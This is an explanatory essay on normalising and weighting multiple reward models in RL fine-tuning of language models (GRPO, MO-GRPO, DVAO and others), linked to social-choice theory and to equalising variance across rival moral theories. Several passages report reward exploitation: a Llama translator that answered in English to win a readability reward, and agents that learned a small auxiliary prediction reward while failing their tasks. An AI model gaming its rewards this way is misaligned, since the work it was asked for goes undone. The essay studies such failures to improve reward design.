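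With only A, B and C to choose from, A and C tie at 1 and B gets 0.93. Adding a dangerous reply that scores 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness widens the harmlessness range, which shrinks C's lead there, so A beats C by 1.5 to 1. If the added reply is instead safe but useless, scoring −2 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, C beats A by 1.5 to 1. Neither added reply comes close to winning, but each changes the result between A and C. Dividing by a standard deviation instead of a range has the same weakness.

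This failure of independence also occurs within a single reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that when annotators disagree, an ideal Bradley–Terry fit ranks replies by their Borda score, the chance of beating a reply drawn at random from the candidates. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of candidates, so adding near-copies of one answer can change it. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three replies. Raising the third reply's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Averaging the two types' rewards gives the same order in both cases.

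If a developer computes each reward's range or standard deviation once, on a fixed set of reference replies, a new reply no longer affects how the others compare. The reference set then determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in another. A set full of dangerous replies gives harmlessness a larger range, and so less weight after rescaling.

Extra data can make the rewards comparable while keeping independence. Suppose annotators judge A and C equally good overall. If a weighted sum describes their judgement, a point of harmlessness is worth 1.5 points of helpfulness, because A and C tie at that rate. Rescaling one reward alone would now contradict the data, so it is no longer permitted. In principle, one reliable judgement of this kind moves two rewards from the second row of the table to the third. Scores for a shared reference reply would instead supply the fixed zero that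 products need.

### Whether a rule must ignore rescaling

Some philosophers and economists reject the test. Sen pointed out in 1977 that a rule that receives only numbers cannot distinguish a doubling of everyone's welfare from a halving of the unit, because both double the numbers. It is reasonable for a rule to ignore a change of unit, but requiring it to ignore a real change in welfare as well is a substantial restriction.

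Morreau and Weymark illustrate this with two options that give two people welfare of (40, 70) and (50, 50). Their rule adds up welfare if everyone reaches a minimum of 25, and otherwise favours the option whose worst-off person does better. The first option wins by 110 to 100. Now suppose that everyone's welfare really falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25). The first option leaves someone below the minimum, so the second wins. Halving the unit of measurement then returns the numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50). The second option should still win, but a rule based only on the numbers must choose the first.

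Morreau and Weymark give the rule the scale along with the numbers. Invariance then requires only that the ranking on a new scale be the translation of the ranking on the old one. A planner can choose almost any rule on one scale and convert it to the others, so the rule no longer has to be a dictatorship. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, they explain, because the meaning of the scale is information that preferences alone do not contain.

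Nebel goes further and applies rules directly to amounts of well-being instead of to numbers. One such rule measures each person's gains and losses as multiples of a fixed gain chosen for that person, then adds up the results. Another counts how many people are above a level chosen separately for each. Neither rule compares one person's well-being with another's, just as we can say that some objects are hotter than boiling water and others are heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight.

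For rewards, the first of these rules is a weighted sum with a stated unit. Suppose the developer counts the gap between the reference reply and A as one unit of helpfulness, and the gap between the reference reply and C as one unit of harmlessness. Moving from A to C then loses 3/4 of a unit of helpfulness and gains 2/3 of a unit of harmlessness, so A scores higher. If retraining doubles all the harmlessness scores, the unit doubles too, and A still scores higher. The weights have a definite meaning, even though they don't come from the preference data.

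The best argument for keeping the test is that nobody could tell which amounts are special. If two assignments of well-being differ only by a permitted change, every comparison between people or options comes out the same in both, yet a rule with special amounts may rank the options differently in each. Nebel replies that people can judge directly that some options are better than others, and can use those judgements to work out the rule. Nebel still accepts that a theory without special amounts is simpler and, other things being equal, preferable.

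That argument has less force for a developer, who is choosing a unit rather than trying to discover one, but the worry about arbitrary numbers has more force. Most changes in the scale of a learned reward, such as those caused by more careful annotators or an extra pass through the data, don't reflect changes in how good the replies are. Nebel gives the example of ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches, a rule with no real significance. Adding the raw scores of two reward models has about as little significance, unless the developer can say what gap on each scale counts as one unit.

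## Standardise each reward, then add

A developer with no reason to favour either reward can at least prevent the rewards' arbitrary units from determining the trade-off between them. The usual method is to rescale the rewards to the same standard deviation and then add them. This needs no new labels, and it makes the weights interpretable. With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, one standard deviation of the first reward offsets two of the second.

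A standard deviation is also a reasonable unit. It measures how much the policy's replies vary on each reward, so a gain of one standard deviation is a roughly similar improvement on either reward. Philosophers have separately argued, on ethical grounds, for giving rival moral theories equal variance.

### Four formulas

| Normalisation | Formula for a score r |
|---|---|
| Range | (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest) |
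| Standard deviation | (r − mean) / standard deviation |
| Quantile range | (r − median) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile) |
| Per-prompt group | (r − group mean) / group standard deviation |

The first three formulas compute their statistics over a set of replies, which could be a fixed collection or the current training batch. The fourth uses only the replies the policy has just sampled for one prompt.

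The range depends entirely on the two most extreme scores, while quantiles ignore rare outliers. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) uses a version without the median to train one controller for several kinds of four-legged robot. It divides each robot's rewards by a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so that robots with large rewards don't dominate the learning. In a group of eight replies, though, the 5th percentile is close to the lowest score, so quantiles give little protection against outliers.

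For language models, per-prompt groups are convenient because GRPO already samples them. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can write several tokens at once. One reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the other counts tokens per step. Each reward is standardised within a group of 32 replies, the two are added, and the totals are standardised again across the batch. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the accuracy, completeness and fluency of image captions, with a weight on each. Both follow the GDPO method of Liu and colleagues. The second standardisation treats every reply in the batch alike, so it changes the size of the update but not the exchange rate between the rewards.

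*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that TRL, a software library for training language models, provides the whole procedure as a single setting, "normalize_then_sum".

### Equal influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a mathematical argument for this method. They measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage, since the advantage is what drives the update. For ordinary GRPO, which adds the raw rewards first, they prove that in a very large group

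correlation(Rᵢ, advantage) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. The numerator is the covariance between reward i and the total, and dividing by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation.

If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ, so a reward's influence grows with its standard deviation. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1. Their correlations with the total are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

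MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding. Every reward then has a variance of 1, and the correlation becomes

correlation(Rᵢ, advantage) = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

K is the number of rewards, Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the others, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. If the rewards are uncorrelated, every Zᵢ is zero, Y is zero, and each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. With two rewards, each correlation is 0.71, whatever the rewards' original spreads.

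The method also passes Sen's test, and the proof takes one line. Replace a reward R by aR + b, with a positive. Its mean μ becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so the standardised score is

(aR + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (R − μ) / σ

which is what it was before. Ordinary GRPO fails the test, as the reversal between A and C showed.

Standardising two rewards before adding them always gives them equal influence, but with three, their influence depends on how they correlate. Suppose a developer trains two helpfulness models that agree perfectly and one harmlessness model that is uncorrelated with them. After standardising, each helpfulness reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, compared with 0.45 for the harmlessness reward, because the sum in effect counts helpfulness twice.

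Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, studied this overlap in models that learn to call software tools. When they standardised across the batch, variation shared between rewards made up 34% of the sum's variance with two rewards and 57% with four. Their remedy transforms the standardised rewards into uncorrelated components before weighting them, but this can give a reward a negative weight. With weights of 1 and 0.3, that happens once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics task where correctness and format were nearly identical by construction, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. With three and four rewards, the remedy raised training rewards but not accuracy on held-out tasks.

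### A translator that answered in English

Ichihara and colleagues tested their method on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards. BLEURT, a learned metric, scored accuracy, and the jReadability formula scored how easy the Japanese was to read. They trained three small models and had GPT-4o-mini compare each model's translations from after training with those from before, so a 50% win rate means no change.

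| Model and method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
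| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models, because the readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores and so dominated the sum. In the most extreme case, Llama avoided difficult Japanese by answering in English. Asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home, it wrote a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote Japanese that scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

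The same failure occurred in translation into Chinese with a different readability score. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised that to 68.7%, and MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

These effects are large, but much of the problem came from a reward that scored text in the wrong language highly. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text, the share fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The judge then preferred GRPO's translations to the starting model's 71.5% of the time, up from 33.2% without the penalty, and MO-GRPO's 74.0% of the time, up from 71.7%. Standardising therefore limited the damage from the faulty reward but added little once the penalty had corrected it.

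The exchange rate also can't explain every difference. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, ranks replies exactly as GRPO does. Yet Llama's readability in Japanese rose to 0.90 with GRPO and only to 0.77 with Dr. GRPO, so the size of the updates evidently matters too. The problem was also smaller in larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO improved readability without reducing accuracy.

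Standardising helped, but dividing each reward by its standard deviation would not be enough to make the English answer lose to the Japanese one. The English answer scores 0.59 higher in readability and 0.12 lower in accuracy, so it wins unless a point of accuracy is worth more than 4.9 points of readability. Across four kinds of text, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its accuracy scores, so dividing by the standard deviations would make a point of accuracy worth only 2.4 to 3.4 points of readability.

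Within one prompt's group, however, the rate depends on the replies. If the group contains only two kinds of reply, one better on the first reward and the other on the second, each reply's two standardised scores are opposites and add to zero. Training then favours neither kind, even if the raw gap is much larger on one reward than on the other. For example, a group of identical Japanese replies and identical English ones would not push the policy towards English.

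The same property can stop useful learning. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a general reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's average score on the general reward from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. They regard this as the right outcome when two rewards conflict and both matter, but a developer who wanted better answers might conclude that the training had achieved nothing.

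### Replies that set the exchange rate

In the household chemicals example, standardising solves the problem that doubling the harmlessness scores caused, because the factor of two cancels. But the ranking still depends on the other replies in the group, which is also a weakness of rescaling by the range.

With only A, B and C in the group, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1.23 and harmlessness 0.82. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes a point of harmlessness worth about 1.5 points of helpfulness, which is almost exactly the rate at which A and C tie. The standardised rewards add up to 0.06 for C, 0.05 for A and −0.11 for B.

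The policy now samples a fourth reply, either D or E. D is safe but unhelpful, scoring −4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. E is harmful and only moderately helpful, scoring 2 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness.

| Group | A | B | C | Fourth reply | Worth of one harmlessness point, in helpfulness points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.06 | | 1.5 |
| With D added | −0.35 | 0.49 | 1.47 | −1.62 | 4.2 |
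| With E added | 1.74 | 0.53 | −0.30 | −1.97 | 0.4 |

C wins clearly when the group includes D, but A wins clearly when E takes D's place. Swapping one reply that nobody would choose for another changes the exchange rate by a factor of ten. The effect of E is especially awkward because a single dangerous reply in the sample makes the policy less sensitive to differences in safety between the others.

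Even with one reward, the sampled failures set the size of the update. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the advantage of G correct replies, each with a reward of 1, after adding k replies with a reward of 0:

advantage of a correct reply = √( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

Suppose correct replies score 1 and failures score 0, and each reward is standardised by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation. A correct reply then gets 0.33 in a group with eight correct replies and one failure, and 0.97 in a group with eight of each. When several rewards are added, each is divided by its own standard deviation, so one unusual reply can also change their relative weights.

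Larger samples give steadier statistics, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists as one reason why training with large batches is often more stable. Computing the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch would also reduce the influence of D and E, since the batch contains hundreds of other replies. The exchange rate still would not be neutral, because a batch with many prompts about chemicals would give a different rate from a batch of recipes.

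Ichihara and colleagues also tried measuring each reward's mean and spread once, on translation data from 2021, and keeping those values fixed throughout training. This did slightly worse than MO-GRPO, but the policy showed no sign of exploiting readability. They conclude that the benefit comes mostly from a reasonable scale, and less from recomputing it for every group. They caution that the statistics differ between kinds of text. Llama's Japanese, for example, had an average readability of 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts. A difference in averages alone would cancel within a prompt, as any constant does, but a difference in spread would not. A policy can also change a reward's spread as it learns.

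### When a reward barely varies

Suppose the user asks for a bread recipe instead. Three replies have the same helpfulness scores as A, B and C, and harmlessness scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02. The replies are indistinguishable on safety, but standardising still turns their harmlessness scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as it did for the chemicals. The most helpful recipe then gets almost the same total as the least helpful one, because a point of harmlessness now counts as much as about 150 points of helpfulness.

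Olaleye and colleagues generalise this by showing that standardising per prompt amounts to training on the raw rewards with the weight of reward k changed from wₖ to wₖ/σₖ(x), where σₖ(x) is its standard deviation on prompt x. The less a reward varies on a prompt, the more each point of it counts, unless all the scores are equal, in which case the reward has no effect. They note that this hardly affects rewards that are either 0 or 1. In a group of four replies, the standard deviation of such a reward is 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four score the same. Learned rewards are continuous, so their standard deviation can be arbitrarily small.

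If the small differences in reward are mostly error, standardising amplifies that error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update that is proportional to 1/variance of the reward, so, all else equal, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth raises the bound a hundredfold. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same effect for a single reward made of true quality plus noise. In its experiments with a Bradley–Terry reward, training without dividing by the standard deviation gave better and more varied answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference.

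Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a more severe failure. Wang trained language models to do household tasks in a text simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and a very small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, only the small rewards differed, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scaled those differences up to the size of differences in success. The models learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Lowering the coefficient on the extra reward from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, because the division cancels the coefficient. Removing the division restored performance to the level reached without the extra reward.

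Wang's models used the standardised sum of the rewards, so the small reward dominated only in groups where the large one was constant. Standardising each reward separately would give the small one a standard deviation of 1 in every group where it varied even slightly.

Whether a small spread is noise depends on the reward, and the standard deviation alone can't settle it. Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent chose among 50 actions and received three rewards with noise of very different sizes. All three favoured the same actions on average, so the reward with the largest spread was simply the least reliable, and standardising rightly reduced its influence. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, assume the opposite, that a large spread within a group is a strong signal and a small one is mostly noise. They multiply the weight of each standardised reward by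 that reward's standard deviation. This cancels the standardising:

wₖ · σₖ · (rₖ − mean) / σₖ = wₖ · (rₖ − mean)

DVAO ranks replies exactly as the raw weighted sum does but uses a different common divisor. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.2% accuracy with DVAO, 39.0% with GRPO on the raw weighted sum, and 38.8% with standardising and adding. Since DVAO and the raw sum have the same exchange rate between rewards, the gain over the raw sum must come from how the size of the updates varies across prompts.

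A reward can also vary when the policy has little left to learn from it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nearly all replies have good format, yet standardising ranks a reply with slightly better format above one with better correctness. Its method reduces a reward's weight as the reward's average approaches its maximum. This improved mathematical correctness over standardising with fixed weights in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, though each setting was run only once. The method needs a known maximum, which Bradley–Terry rewards don't have.

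A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum for the denominator. The controller for four-legged robots divides by the quantile range or by 1, whichever is larger, so small rewards stay small. But that minimum is in the reward's own units. Doubling the scores can raise the quantile range above 1, so the safeguard brings back some of the dependence on units that standardising was meant to remove.

### Preserving designed ratios

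Robot engineers often write a dozen or more reward terms by hand and choose a coefficient for each. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) describes a throwing task in which the penalty on abrupt changes of action has a coefficient of −0.001 and the penalty on joint torque has a coefficient of −0.0000025. Standardising each term separately would cancel these coefficients. Multiplying the torque penalty by a million would leave its standardised score unchanged, by the same one-line proof that makes MO-GRPO attractive.

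Munn and colleagues therefore compute an advantage for each term, subtract its mean, and divide all of them by the same number:

normalised Aₖ = (Aₖ − mean of Aₖ) / standard deviation of (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_K)

The sum has a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the updates a steady size, and the ratios between the terms stay as designed. In the household chemicals example, this rule keeps A first with or without D and E, because it ranks replies by their raw totals, but it puts C first if the harmlessness scores double. Standardising each reward before adding prevents that doubling from changing the ranking, but leaves the ranking sensitive to whether D and E are included.

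There is little direct evidence that preserving the ratios improves performance. Munn and colleagues' full method beat the standard algorithm by an average of 9.5% over 15 tasks, but it also removes conflicts between the terms' gradients. Without that step, the method gained only 0.2%. Munn and colleagues did not test standardising the terms separately.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on code generation, using seven rewards weighted from 0.05 to 0.60. Its method keeps the weighted sum and changes only the common divisor, which it computes from the correlations between the rewards. On the average of four benchmarks, it beat separate standardising at all four model sizes, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and ordinary GRPO, which keeps the same ratios, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The advantage therefore seems to come from the divisor rather than the ratios. GRPO and separate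 standardising were within 0.2 points of each other at three of the four sizes.

Another objection is that equal influence is often the wrong goal. With five uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, including the one the developer cares about most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, attributes a failed run with five standardised rewards to this dilution. It recommends giving the secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. Three variants also failed, but one crashed and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about the rule. Ichihara and colleagues accept that some rewards, such as safety and style, should not count equally, and suggest adding weights after standardising.

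Designed ratios between rewards are worth preserving because somebody chose them, but the ratio between two learned rewards is usually an accident of annotation and training. Many recipes contain both kinds of ratio, and a method from robotics can be used to treat them differently. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) sorts the reward terms for a walking robot with an arm into three groups, for locomotion, manipulation and foot contact. It adds the terms within each group at their designed ratios, then standardises the three resulting advantages and adds those. A language model developer could likewise combine the hand-written penalties for length and format at their chosen ratios, then standardise their total, rather than each penalty, before adding it to the standardised learned rewards.

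## Giving rival moral theories an equal say

Moral philosophers face a similar problem, and some of them also solve it by equalising variance. A person may be unsure which moral theory is true. They might give 60% credence to utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and 40% to a theory of strict duties. A common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory (CW below) is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true, and the expectation weights each theory by the person's credence in it:

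expected choiceworthiness of A = credence₁ · CW₁(A) + credence₂ · CW₂(A) + …

The weights in this sum have a clear meaning because credences are probabilities, but the units don't. Although a theory can imply that murder is much worse than lying, it usually implies nothing about how that difference compares with differences in a rival theory.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the problem by comparing utilitarianism that values total well-being with utilitarianism that values average well-being. In a world with one person, the total and the average are equal, so one could equate the two theories' units. But in a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's well-being by one unit would then count for eight billion on the total view and one on the average view. The total view would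 determine almost every choice, even for someone who thought it very unlikely to be correct. Equating the units in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people would make the average view dominate instead.

### Equal ranges

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed the principle of equity among moral theories as a solution. In each situation, the best available option under each theory gets the same maximum score, and the worst gets the same minimum score. This is the range formula from the previous section, with theories in place of rewards.

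Economists have studied a similar rule for people, called relative utilitarianism. It scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, then adds up the scores across people. Lotteries determine the scores in between. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, that outcome scores 0.9. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. They mainly weaken independence, letting the ranking of two options depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other, as measured by lotteries that involve other options.

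Critics of Lockhart's rule called it arbitrary. Amartya Sen had already pointed out that one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and the sum of their scores to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart equalised the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the maximum and the mean.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that these alternatives fail a simple test. Suppose one theory scores nine options at 10 and one at 0, while another scores nine at 0 and one at 10. The two theories should get equal influence. But the maximum is 1 point above the mean on the first theory and 9 points above it on the second, so equalising that distance gives the first theory nine times the influence. Equalising either the range or the variance treats the two alike.

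The range has a different weakness in that it ignores everything between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. With equal ranges, lying is as bad under the absolutist theory as going from the best of those outcomes to the worst is under the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

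A smaller example, with ten possible options, shows how normalizing by range differs from normalizing by variance. Absolutism scores the five honest options 1 and the five dishonest ones 0. Utilitarianism scores one option 10, four options 6, four options 4 and one option 0. The choice is between a lie that scores 6 on utilitarianism and an honest answer that scores 4.

| | Equal ranges | Equal variance |
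|---|---|---|
| Advantage of honesty on absolutism | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Advantage of the lie on utilitarianism | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Credence in absolutism above which honesty wins | 17% | 29% |

For someone with 25% credence in absolutism, equal ranges favour honesty by 0.25 to 0.15, while equal variance favours the lie by 0.62 to 0.50. The two methods disagree more when extreme options are rarer. With 1,000 options, half of them dishonest and still only one at each utilitarian extreme, the ranges stay the same, so the credence in absolutism required for honesty to win under equal ranges is still 17%. But utilitarianism's standard deviation falls from 2.4 to 1.0, which raises the credence required under equal variance to 49%.

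### Two arguments for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge normalisations by a principle of equal say, under which two theories should influence a person's actions equally if the person has equal credence in them. They give two ways to make this exact, one of which treats influence as a distance.

1. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects a decision, so it has no say.
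2. With n options, a theory's scores p₁, …, pₙ are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The theories with no say form a line, on which all the coordinates are equal.
3. A theory's say is its distance from the nearest point on that line, where every coordinate equals the theory's mean score m.
4. That distance is √((p₁ − m)² + … + (pₙ − m)²), which is √n times the standard deviation.
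5. Since n is the same for every theory, equal say requires equal standard deviations, and so equal variances.

With two options, the distance is proportional to the gap between their scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of three theories that score two options −4 and 1, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. The gaps are 5, 1 and 3, so before normalisation the theories lie 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1 from the line.

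Step 4 relies on straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equalising the ranges. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this reason isn't conclusive.

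Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose a person knows nothing about the balance of the other theories and adds a tiny credence p to theory T. This can change the choice between options A and B only if they were almost tied under the other theories. The chance of a tie that close is proportional to p times the gap between the values T assigns to A and B. If the choice does change, the improvement by T's standards equals that gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and adding up the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. If only the chance of changing the decision mattered, and not the size of the improvement, the result would be the average absolute gap instead.

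Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because it is the only measure that both arguments can support, though each argument needs a particular assumption to reach it. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked with them on the problem, is less confident and describes the search for a principled normalisation as having failed "in a certain sense". It adds that, apart from dictatorships, any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle can be manipulated by lying about one's utilities.

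### Which options count

Lockhart's rule is narrow, meaning that it rescales the theories separately in each situation, much as GRPO rescales rewards for each prompt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad rule, which uses one scale for all the situations a person might face. They prove that any narrow statistical rule can recommend going round in circles, using three theories:

| Option | R (40% credence) | S (30%) | T (30%) |
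|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule gives every theory the same gap between the two options, so the option preferred by theories with more total credence wins. B therefore beats A with 70% of the credence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%.

A narrow rule also can't treat a decision as mattering more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a small lie might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, but rescaling within that one decision gives both theories equal stakes.

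The broad rule is much harder to apply because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that their rule is meant to define the correct choice, not to be a procedure for making it.

A more basic difficulty is that the variance over all possible options depends on how much weight each option gets. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by the person's fundamental prior, the credences they start from before any evidence. Using current credences would change the exchange rate between theories whenever the person learned something. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds it implausible that what someone should do now depends on the priors they once had, and cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies this choice of weights. This gap is serious because the weights can change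 the result substantially. In the ten-option example, changing how common the extreme options were moved the threshold from 29% to 49%.

The weights are also needed for theories without upper or lower limits. Total utilitarianism has no best possible world, because one can always add another happy person. Its range over all possible options is therefore infinite, but its variance can still be finite if the weights make extreme worlds improbable enough.

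A theory that only ranks options has no defined variance, so MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), choose a method based on the information the theories provide. They use the Borda score for theories that only rank options, equal variance for theories with measurable gaps between options but no common unit, and expected choiceworthiness directly for theories with a common unit.

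### Small stakes and split theories

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves raise a further objection, which is that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that almost nothing matters, an accurate scale should perhaps show that, but giving every theory equal variance prevents it.

A theory that condemns one option in 10,000 and treats the rest as equally good has such a small standard deviation that the condemned option falls 100 standard deviations below the others. For a theory that condemns half of all options, the gap is only 2 standard deviations. If the two theories conflict over that one option, the first prevails with any credence above 2%. A defender can reply that the first theory has no influence on choices among the other options, so its entire say goes to the one distinction it makes. But this reply helps only those who already accept that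 theories should have an equal say.

The method also needs a definition of what counts as one theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a vote in which each theory's budget equals its credence and casting v votes uses v² of it. With 60% credence, utilitarianism gets 0.77 votes and beats deontology (duty-based ethics), which gets 0.63 votes with 40%. If deontology is split into two versions that agree about this case, each with 20%, they get a combined 0.89 votes and win. Giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence prevents such a split from changing the result, as does scaling the theories to equal variance and weighting them by credence.

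But a version of the problem returns when theories share a unit. Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill, first combine such theories into one and then normalise the result. Suppose a person has 20% credence in each of two versions of a theory, and the versions' scores are uncorrelated. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.28 if we normalise them separately and 0.40 if we combine them first. Deciding that two theories share a unit can therefore increase their joint influence by about 40%, even though the person's credences haven't changed.

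### Do some theories share a real unit?

Equal say would matter less if moral theories had a discoverable common unit. Sepielli once suggested finding options on which two theories agree and scaling the theories so that their differences in value between those options match. Average and total utilitarianism show why this is difficult. They agree when comparing worlds with one person and when comparing worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, but matching them at each size gives completely different exchange rates. Sepielli later gave up the proposal because of conflicts like this.

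Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that we work out how two moral theories' scales compare from judgements about what it is rational to do when unsure between them. For example, someone might have 10% credence in a theory that forbids lying and 90% in one that favours a certain lie. If they find it equally reasonable to tell the lie or not, it must be nine times as bad on the first theory as it is good on the second. Ecoffet and Lehman, citing an axiomatic approach developed by Stefan Riedener, propose inferring a common scale from many human judgements of this kind. Their proposal resembles asking annotators which of two replies is better overall. The weakness is that people need firm judgements about some cases of moral uncertainty before the method can help them with others.

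A real unit can also lead to results many people would reject. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a near-absolutist theory on which one may lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the theory agrees with utilitarianism about the value of a life, a credence of 0.0001% in it is enough to forbid a lie that would save billions of people. Equal variance might be a sensible way to limit this problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, even if the theories are comparable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say is any evidence of how theories actually compare.

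Brian Hedden argues that total and average utilitarianism cannot be compared at all. Jennifer Carr questions whether we should model moral uncertainty as credence in complete theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that people usually have credence in particular claims, such as that eating meat is permissible, but reply that how much such a claim matters still depends on the complete theories on which it is true.

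Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, went further and recommended following the theory one has the most credence in. This needs no common unit, and they argued that it gives consistent choices over time. Gustafsson later found a case that counts against both this approach and narrow normalisation.

In this case, a person has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to hear a new argument that will favour one of them, raising it to, say, 60%. If it favours the first theory, they will choose between an option that scores 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option that scores 4 on both. If it favours the second theory, the scores are the other way round. With only two options, the favourite-theory rule, the Borda rule and the narrow range and variance rules all side with the more credible theory, so the person always takes the uneven option.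 But on the assumption that either theory is true, the expected value of that plan is

0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4

Always taking the even option gives 4. The person knows in advance that their plan is worse whichever theory is true.

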